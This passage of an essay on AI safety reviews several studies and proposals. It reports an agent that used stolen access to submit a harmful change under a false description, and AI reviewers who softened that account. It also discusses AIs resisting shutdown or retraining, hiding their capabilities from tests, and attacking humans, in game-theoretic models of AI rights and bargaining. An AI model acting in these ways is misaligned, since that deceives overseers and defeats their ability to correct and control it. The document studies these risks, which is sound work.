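These reviewers made several mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen access to submit a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The first reviewer did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second reviewer said the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, since the agent had approval from the message board.

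Wijk and colleagues found no specific case of a reviewer lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed one. The reviewers also supplied much of the evidence against the attackers, so they were not simply shielding the attackers. Poor judgement could explain the reviewers' lenient descriptions as well as loyalty could. Either may have much the same effect for someone who relies on one model to check another.

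The reviewers' errors also make the other findings less certain. The investigators could not check every classification by hand. They estimate that they had data on a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries the agents had falsified, though all those the investigators found were small and obvious tests. The totals for messages and participants depend less on the reviewers' judgement than the accounts of motive do.

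### Experiments on norms

The Hugging Face incident had no comparison group, so nobody can tell which of its conditions mattered most. Controlled experiments are better for that, but they usually put agents in much simpler situations.

GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues described in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), tests whether agents can share a resource without destroying it. In one version, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. After each month's catch, the remaining fish double, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tonnes, the remaining 50 grow back to 100. If each takes 15, the remaining 25 grow only to 50, which is too little for the same catch the next month. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models, and even the best kept the resource going in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Agents did better when they could talk to each other and when the researchers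 prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) looked at how such behaviour changes over generations. Agents could give some of their resources to a partner, who received twice the amount. Each agent knew something about how its partner had treated others. The most successful half survived into the next generation, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Groups running Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more generous over time, while those running GPT-4o did not. When agents could also punish a partner by giving up some of their own resources to take away some of the partner's, the Claude groups did better still, but groups running the other models did not benefit.

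In later work, stronger reasoning did not reliably improve cooperation. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had agents contribute to a common fund whose returns everyone shared. Each agent chose between a group whose members could pay to punish each other and a group without punishment. Some ordinary language models kept contributions high. Models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 series, often cooperated poorly, because an agent earns more by letting others contribute.

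The agents in the Hugging Face incident came from a later generation of models and showed little of this selfishness. Their situation was also different, because one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others with similar tasks, and sharing it usually took only a message. A game about money may therefore be a poor guide to how models behave in a joint project.

None of these three experiments tested whether agents would protect a weak outsider. The fishing agents were equals who depended on the same lake, and the other games also rewarded members for cooperating with each other. In Chassang's simulations, humans were the weak outsiders, and the agents' commitment to them declined over time.

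### From today's agents to a lasting population

Today's language models are trained on human writing, which probably affects both their restraint and their readiness to join in. The agents in the incident wrote about fairness, altruism, owners and vetoes, much as people do at work. Some also reasoned that something was acceptable because their peers were doing it, as people do. Agents that repeatedly redesigned themselves might lose both habits.

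Agents with many different designs would share fewer habits of reasoning, so hundreds of them might not respond to a message in the same way. Their projects would conflict more often, giving some a reason to expose or resist others. But they might misread one another's rules, and those with similar designs could still combine against the rest. The incident gives no evidence of how agents would divide if their origins and interests differed, because nearly everyone on the board had the same origin and wanted much the same thing.

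It also took place where Drexler's safeguards should have been easiest to apply, since OpenAI ran all the agents in its test, yet it still failed to keep them apart. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish agents that one organisation governs, agents that several organisations govern under agreed rules, and agents in open environments with no central authority. Any one organisation has less control at each step. mishka's population would live in an open environment, where nobody could order the agents to stop talking, replace a model that too many of them shared, or switch them all off.

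## Whether trade and legal rights would keep humans safe

A population of AI agents might never develop rules that protect humans, and humans might find this out too late to act. Some writers therefore want humans to bring AI systems into the existing legal order now, as parties that own property and trade, while humans still own the computers, run the courts and write the laws. These writers hope that AIs would then respect human rights because the AIs would gain more from trading with humans than from attacking them.

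### Why present law could lead to conflict

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein consider AI systems that want things humans do not want, can anticipate what others will do, and are very roughly as capable as humans. Under present law, a company owns its AI system and may switch it off or retrain it. The company often has good reason to do so, because a system whose goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The AI has a reason to resist, because either step would stop it from pursuing its current goals. If it resists, governments will probably side with the company, so the AI may have to treat humans in general as opponents.

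Salib and Goldstein model this as a game with two players, humans and AIs. Each can attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently, or leave the other alone. The AIs' payoff comes first:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Humans and AIs each do better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of 0 against a hostile one. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would give them 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish AIs doesn't help, because an AI that already expects humans to shut it down has nothing more to lose.

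The figures are illustrative, but the result depends on how they rank. If attacking a peaceful opponent brought only 2,500, each side would prefer peace as long as it trusted the other to keep it. Salib and Goldstein use the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

### Why a right not to be harmed is not enough

An obvious remedy is to give AIs a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. Companies could still make them work almost entirely for human purposes. Salib and Goldstein represent this by raising what AIs get when they submit:

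| | Humans exploit AIs | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs obey | 1,500 / 3,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

AIs now do better by obeying, which gets them 1,500 rather than 1,000, and humans do better by exploiting them. This outcome is peaceful but strange, because humans are safe only while they treat AIs badly. If humans left the AIs alone instead, the AIs could gain 5,000 by attacking.

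The peace is also fragile, because it depends on the size of the payoffs. The right moves 1,500 from humans to AIs. It has to move more than 1,000, or AIs would rather attack, and it has to leave humans with more than 3,000, or they would rather leave AIs alone. No right of this kind can meet both conditions and keep the peace unless an unopposed attack would otherwise bring humans more than 4,000.

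AIs might not believe the promise either. Everything the right gives to AIs comes from humans, so humans would always be tempted to take it back. The temptation grows if humans expect AIs to become stronger, because a rival is easier to defeat before it catches up.

A rule against harming individuals, like mishka's, mostly grants a right of this kind. mishka relies on strong agents supporting the rule because they are unsure how they will rank in the future. Salib and Goldstein instead look for rights that make both humans and AIs richer.

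### How contracts change the game

Enforceable contracts can give both parties a reason to trade honestly. In Salib and Goldstein's example, buyer and seller each get a payoff of 3 from an honest sale and 1 if there is no sale. Without courts, a party that cheats gets 5 and the victim gets 0, so nobody trades. If a court makes cheaters pay compensation, cheating brings only 2, and both parties do better by keeping their word.

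Humans and AIs could not simply sign a contract not to attack each other. A successful attacker would destroy the court along with the victim. But they could sign millions of small contracts that courts can enforce. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes, for instance. Each trade brings each side 3, so after 1,667 trades both have earned more than 5,000, which is the most that either could have gained by attacking at the start. The game then looks like this:

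| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs trade | 0 / 5,000 | over 5,000 / over 5,000 |

With contract rights, peace is the best outcome for both sides, but mutual attack is also stable, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Contract rights therefore turn the dilemma into a problem of trust. That problem is easier to solve, but each side still needs reason to expect that the other won't attack.

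Whether trade keeps the peace also depends on how much both sides value future trades. The calculation gives a trade next year the same weight as a trade today. Salib and Goldstein say that giving later trades less weight would generally just mean more trades were needed. But if each trade counts for over 0.06 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth less than 5,000, which is too little to keep the peace. If both sides discount the future by 10 per cent a year, trading once a day forever is worth about 10,400, which is enough, but trading once a week is worth only about 1,500.

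To make contracts useful, AIs would also need property rights and the right to sue over injuries (tort claims). Without property rights, anyone could take what an AI had earned. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Inquisition in Portugal, which seized the assets of the merchants it imprisoned. Foreign merchants could not recover what the prisoners owed them and became reluctant to trade with Portugal. Owning property would also give AIs something to lose, so courts could deter them with fines. If AIs could not sue over injuries, humans could threaten to destroy an AI unless it accepted their terms. Salib and Goldstein think political rights, such as the vote, are probably unnecessary.

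Some evidence suggests that trade makes peace more likely. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But these studies only involved humans with broadly similar abilities, so they provide little evidence about what happens when one side no longer needs the other.

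### AI personhood in law

Salib and Goldstein point out that AI systems, however capable, currently have no legal rights or duties. The law treats them as property. But nearly every country lets corporations make contracts, own things and sue, so a legal person does not have to be human or conscious.

Lawmakers have so far shown little wish to extend legal personhood to AI. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", but the Commission did not propose it. Utah passed a law in 2024 that stops its public bodies from recognising AI systems as legal persons.

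*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies grant for practical reasons, and argues that they can grant some parts without the rest. For example, a court might need an identifiable AI that it can penalise for breaking a contract, whether or not the AI is conscious. Lawmakers could therefore grant AIs the rights that Salib and Goldstein want but withhold the vote. They could also withdraw those rights later, which makes the approach flexible but gives AIs no assurance that the rights will last.

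The law would also need a way to identify each AI. If a court fined one copy of a model, it would have to decide whether the other copies had to pay too.

### Barnett's argument and the burglars

Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) builds on Salib and Goldstein's proposal and adds an argument about honesty. He expects AI agents with goals of their own to appear before any of them could take over the world. As long as humans can shut down or retrain any AI that reveals such goals, AIs have a reason to hide them, and humans have to keep outwitting increasingly capable systems. An AI that owned itself and could earn money would have less to fear from revealing its goals. Barnett would still keep some controls on AIs. He also thinks humans would lose little by granting these freedoms if alignment turned out to be easy, because aligned AIs could give away their income.

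One commenter compared giving AIs legal rights to stopping burglary by giving the burglars the money. The commenter argued that an AI will look for ways to get what it wants, whatever the law forbids. An AI barred from owning property may try to own it secretly, while one allowed to own property may try to evade taxes or stockpile weapons. In the commenter's example, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible can make more of them with property than without, but might make still more if it also started a pandemic that killed the people in its way.

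Barnett replies that laws can be written so that most AIs, even those with very unusual goals, have no good reason to break them. An AI that wanted paperclips and was about as capable as a human would do better to buy them than to steal them and risk deactivation. Barnett accepts that this would not work for an AI that valued stealing for its own sake, but thinks such goals would be rare.

Both sides have a point, because legal rights give an AI more to lose but don't remove the temptation to commit crimes. Property works like the deposits in Ruan's design. If an AI could double its property through a crime but would lose all of it if humans caught it, the chance of being caught has to be above 50 per cent to deter it. Humans would therefore have to catch most offenders, even as AI systems keep getting better at hiding.

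The commenter also thinks Barnett relies too much on human experience. Most people never seriously look for ways to profit from crime because they want to fit in, and AIs may not share this wish. Barnett answers that much of human social behaviour comes from cultures learning what works, and that AIs in similar situations should learn similar habits. If he is wrong, this would matter most once AIs worked as judges, police and auditors, because the law would then depend on agents that also needed watching.

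### Voluntary cooperation and the orangutans

*Gaming the Future*, a 2022 book by Allison Duettmann, Mark Miller and Christine Peterson, sets out a broader programme of voluntary cooperation. People and AIs would deal with one another only in ways that every party chose, and secure computer systems would make it hard for anyone to use force. They would not need to agree on values, and no single AI or government would be in charge.

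A common reply is that humans in such a society would be in the position of orangutans in ours. Humans trade with one another, but a company that wants to clear a forest does not negotiate with the orangutans living there, because they have nothing to sell that the company could not take. Orangutans keep their forest only where some humans have decided to protect it.

Barnett thinks humans would be better placed than wild animals because they can negotiate, make plans and form agreements. They might also use technology to improve their own abilities. But colonial powers dispossessed peoples who could also negotiate. Humans would also need something to offer, and whether they had it would depend mostly on how long AIs needed them.

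### Better than fighting, but worse than before AI

Biologists call a relationship that benefits both partners mutualism. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, argues that bargaining cannot be relied on to keep a relationship mutualistic. Bargaining guarantees each party only its disagreement point, which is what it would end up with if the bargaining failed. Mutualism requires humans to be better off than their baseline before AI existed, and a bargain can leave them below it. Similarly, a shopkeeper who pays a gang for protection is better off than if he refused, but worse off than if he had never met the gang.

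In Mohseni's model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. Humans get a share x and the AI gets the rest.

- The human payoff is u_H(x) = 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive resources are in human hands.
- The AI's output is G(x) = κ(1 − x), where κ is its capability, as long as humans get at least x̄, the share that sustains human labour, institutions and infrastructure. If they get less, the output is only θκ(1 − x). Here θ is the AI's independence of humans, which runs from 0 (complete dependence) to 1 (complete independence).
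- The AI's payoff is u_A(x) = (1 − α)G(x) + αu_H(x), where α is its alignment. An AI with α = 0 cares only about its own output, and one with α = 1 cares only about the human payoff.

Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1, so their baseline payoff is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. If AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, humans reach the same payoff when 4x = 1, so they need a share of 0.25.

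If bargaining failed, humans could lose part of what they had before, through war or because the AI outbid them for land and energy. If they would lose half, their disagreement point is about 0.32, and a share of just under 0.10 would be worth the same to them. They would accept any share between 0.10 and 0.25 rather than have no deal, even though any share in that range would leave them worse off than before AI.

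### What humans can bargain with

An AI that does not care about humans gives them resources only to keep its own output up. Without their help, it produces θκ, where θ is its independence. With their help, it produces κ(1 − x), where x is the humans' share of resources, so it accepts a deal only if 1 − x is greater than θ. Humans need a share of at least 0.25. If the share that sustains their labour is no larger than that, trade alone can keep them above their baseline only while the AI's independence is below 0.75. At an independence of 0.6, the AI would accept any human share up to 0.4, so a deal that benefits both is possible. At 0.8, it would give up no more than 0.2, which is less than humans need.

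This condition does not depend on how capable the AI is, because a more capable AI gains more from human help but also produces more on its own, in the same proportion. A very capable AI that still needed human-run chip factories might be a better partner than a weaker one that needed nothing from humans.

Even an AI that depends on humans may give them little. If it has nearly all the bargaining power, it gives them only enough to keep them working or to make the deal no worse for them than having none, whichever is more. In the example, this leaves humans with as little as half their earlier welfare. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of parameter values in the model. In 62 per cent of them, a deal could benefit both sides without any alignment, but the bargaining produced such a deal in only 37 per cent. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities.

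Trade also works poorly for people who compete with each other. If several identical groups of humans can supply what the AI needs, they undercut each other until each gets no more than its disagreement point. In another of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5 per cent of the population controls the AI's essential inputs, such as chips. Even with no alignment, the elite stays above its baseline until the AI's independence passes 0.92. The rest of the population needs an alignment of 0.81 to stay above its baseline when independence is only 0.5. This is a problem for Salib and Goldstein, who expect billions of separate contracts between AIs and whoever is willing to trade, because such a market could make the owners of chip factories rich while doing little for everyone else.

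Salib and Goldstein think human work could stay valuable for a long time because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can produce 1,000 designs or 100 meals in an hour, while a human can produce one design or two meals. The AI gives up ten designs for each meal it makes, so it gains by trading humans five designs per meal, even though it makes meals faster than they do. But feeding and housing the human takes land and energy. If the AI could use that land and energy to produce more than it gains from the human's meals, it would do better to take them. In Mohseni's terms, comparative advantage keeps θ below 1, but humans need it below 0.75.

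Humans also have leverage if they can damage the AI. Let γ be the fraction of the AI's potential output that they could destroy if bargaining failed. In the same example, an AI without alignment will leave humans above their baseline only if 0.25 is less than 1 − θ + γ. At an independence of 0.9, γ must exceed 0.15. Once the AI is fully independent, humans must be able to destroy more than a quarter of its potential output. Salib and Goldstein suggest one possible method, a "dead hand" system that would automatically destroy resources valuable to AIs after a takeover.

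This leverage shrinks as the AI grows. If humans could destroy half of an AI's output today, and its output grew tenfold while their weapons stayed the same, they could destroy only 5 per cent of it. The AI would also be better off without humans, so it would have a reason to disarm them quietly if it could.

### How much the AI would have to care

When an AI no longer needs humans or fears them, only its concern for them can keep them above their baseline. Mohseni proves that a fully independent AI needs an alignment of at least κx_h / (κx_h + b_H), where x_h is the share humans need and b_H is their baseline payoff. This holds however the two sides bargain. If the AI has all the bargaining power, the requirement rises to κ / (κ + u_H′(x_h)), where u_H′(x_h) is how much humans would gain from a little more than that share. With s = 4, the results are:

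| AI capability (κ) | Minimum under any bargain | Requirement if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.975 | 0.985 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.999 |

The exact figures depend on the units in which the model measures each side's payoff, but in any fixed units the requirement approaches 1, because a more capable AI gives up more of its own output when it leaves the same share to humans.

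This assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable, so that it always finds more valuable uses for extra resources as it becomes more capable. An AI would need much less alignment if it wanted only a limited amount of something, or if it made humans more productive as quickly as it improved itself. If s were always equal to κ, the requirement in the last column would stay at about 0.73. Mohseni accepts that the assumption could be false, but points out that humans need some minimum of land, food and energy no matter how good technology becomes.

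The AI's concern for humans also has to track their actual welfare. Suppose an AI has an alignment of 0.9, but its measure of human welfare responds only a tenth as strongly as it should to changes in that welfare. In the model, it behaves like an AI with an alignment of 0.47. An AI with a distorted concept of a person could have this problem, so a rights arrangement may still depend on the shared concepts it was meant to do without.

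### Promises from a party that is getting stronger

An AI that still depends on humans could promise to treat them well later. But once it is stronger, it gains by asking for better terms for itself. Humans know this now, so they have reason to doubt the promise. Political scientists use the same reasoning to explain why a declining country may start a war that both sides would rather avoid.

Mohseni models bargaining between humans and AI over two periods. After the first, humans can halt the development of more capable AI and keep the deal they have. They do so if they expect the later deal to be worse for them, even when some other deal would have left both sides better off. Humans would not need to halt development if the AI could commit in advance to a fair split. But that commitment would have to bind a system that might later outwit whoever enforced it, so the best time to arrange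 it is while humans still have leverage.

Partial alignment can make wasteful halts more common. Mohseni worked through an example with many combinations of later independence and bargaining power. Wasteful halts occurred in 65 per cent of the combinations when the AI had no alignment, 86 per cent at an alignment of 0.8, 43 per cent at 0.99, and none from 0.998 upwards. A fairly well-aligned AI gives humans such a good deal in the first period that they have more to lose by continuing.

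This also weakens the case for contracts. Salib and Goldstein note that their peaceful outcome requires a series of trades with no known end. If both sides can estimate when humans will have nothing left to sell, attacking becomes worth more than trading to the end once fewer than 1,667 trades remain. Each side would want to attack just before the other did, and because both could foresee this, trust could fail years earlier. Uncertainty about the date, or anything that kept human work useful, would help keep the peace.

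Humans also have to know when to halt an AI. If they would halt any AI they found to be highly capable, every such AI would have a reason to hide its ability, including aligned ones that want to keep running. Suppose continuing is worth 100 to an AI and tests catch 70 per cent of those that hide their ability. Hiding would give the AI a 30 per cent chance of continuing, worth 30 on average, so it would hide whenever the drawbacks of hiding came to less than 30. Hiding would therefore not be evidence of bad intentions. Barnett's offer of freedom could remove the motive to hide, but only if humans gave up the option of halting AIs simply for being capable.

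### Keeping aligned AIs in the majority

Even if the first independent AIs cared about humans, they might not last, because selection would work against generous AIs, as it does in Chassang's farming game. Mohseni finds that misaligned variants spread if their average penalty is smaller than the share of resources that aligned ones give away. If aligned AIs leave humans a quarter of their resources, and misaligned ones lose half of theirs when caught, monitors have to catch more than half of the misaligned AIs to stop them from spreading.

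AIs might do the monitoring themselves. Suppose a fully aligned population would catch 90 per cent of offenders, and proportionally fewer as misaligned variants replaced aligned AIs. Aligned AIs could then hold off the misaligned variants only while those made up less than 44 per cent of the population. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch, which becomes difficult if nobody outside it can understand what its members are doing.

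### If humans no longer matter, or other AIs defend them

Salib and Goldstein would accept some of this. They limit their claim to AIs in a wide middle range of capability, excluding the most capable systems because these "may simply not need anything from humans" and might risk nothing by attacking them. Their proposal could make the period of middle-range AIs safer and give humans time to prepare for the most capable ones. How much time depends on when AIs can run mines, power stations and chip factories without human help, rather than on when they first outperform humans in tests.

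Barnett is more hopeful about the period after that, because an AI that needs nothing from humans also has less reason to harm them. Most people today likewise have no reason to fight hunter-gatherers, who control nothing that other people want. Barnett thinks humans could have a comfortable retirement even in less than ideal cases. Mohseni agrees that humans would keep their baseline if the AI left alone everything they had. But an AI with insatiable goals would want their land and energy, and could take these without violence by outbidding humans.

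Mohseni adds that humans may want more than comfort. If they also value being able to correct the AI, it has to care enough about humans to accept correction, however limited its goals are. The more likely they are to correct it, the more it has to care. In one version of the model, control counts for half of human welfare and the AI's goal is fully satisfied. Raising the chance of correction from 25 to 50 per cent then raises the alignment needed from a third to a half.

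Both models mostly treat AIs as one party. This makes sense if AIs combine against humans, but it leaves out the possibility that some AIs would defend human claims against other AIs, which the rights proposal depends on. Competition between AIs to trade with humans would not be enough, because it cannot raise the human share above 1 − θ, a limit that falls to zero as AIs become independent. Defence by other AIs could work differently, because it would add to γ, the damage an attacker has to fear.

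Suppose four fully independent AIs have equal power, and one considers taking resources that humans need. Humans can do it no serious harm, but each of the other three would respond by destroying 10 per cent of the aggressor's potential output. The total loss would be 30 per cent, which is more than the 25 per cent needed to protect the humans' share. If one of the three stayed out, the loss would be 20 per cent, too little to deter the aggressor. A smaller human claim would be easier to defend. If resources became 20 times as productive in human hands, humans would need a share of only 0.05, and a single defender would be enough.

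Mohseni replies that once humans lose their leverage, whether laws still protect them depends on who enforces those laws. The enforcer would have to be an AI that cares about humans or one with a built-in constraint, and either is a form of alignment. Mohseni overlooks a third kind of enforcer, an AI that defends human claims because the same rule protects its own. Such an AI would not need to care about humans, but it would lose this motive if the AIs agreed on a rule that protected only themselves.
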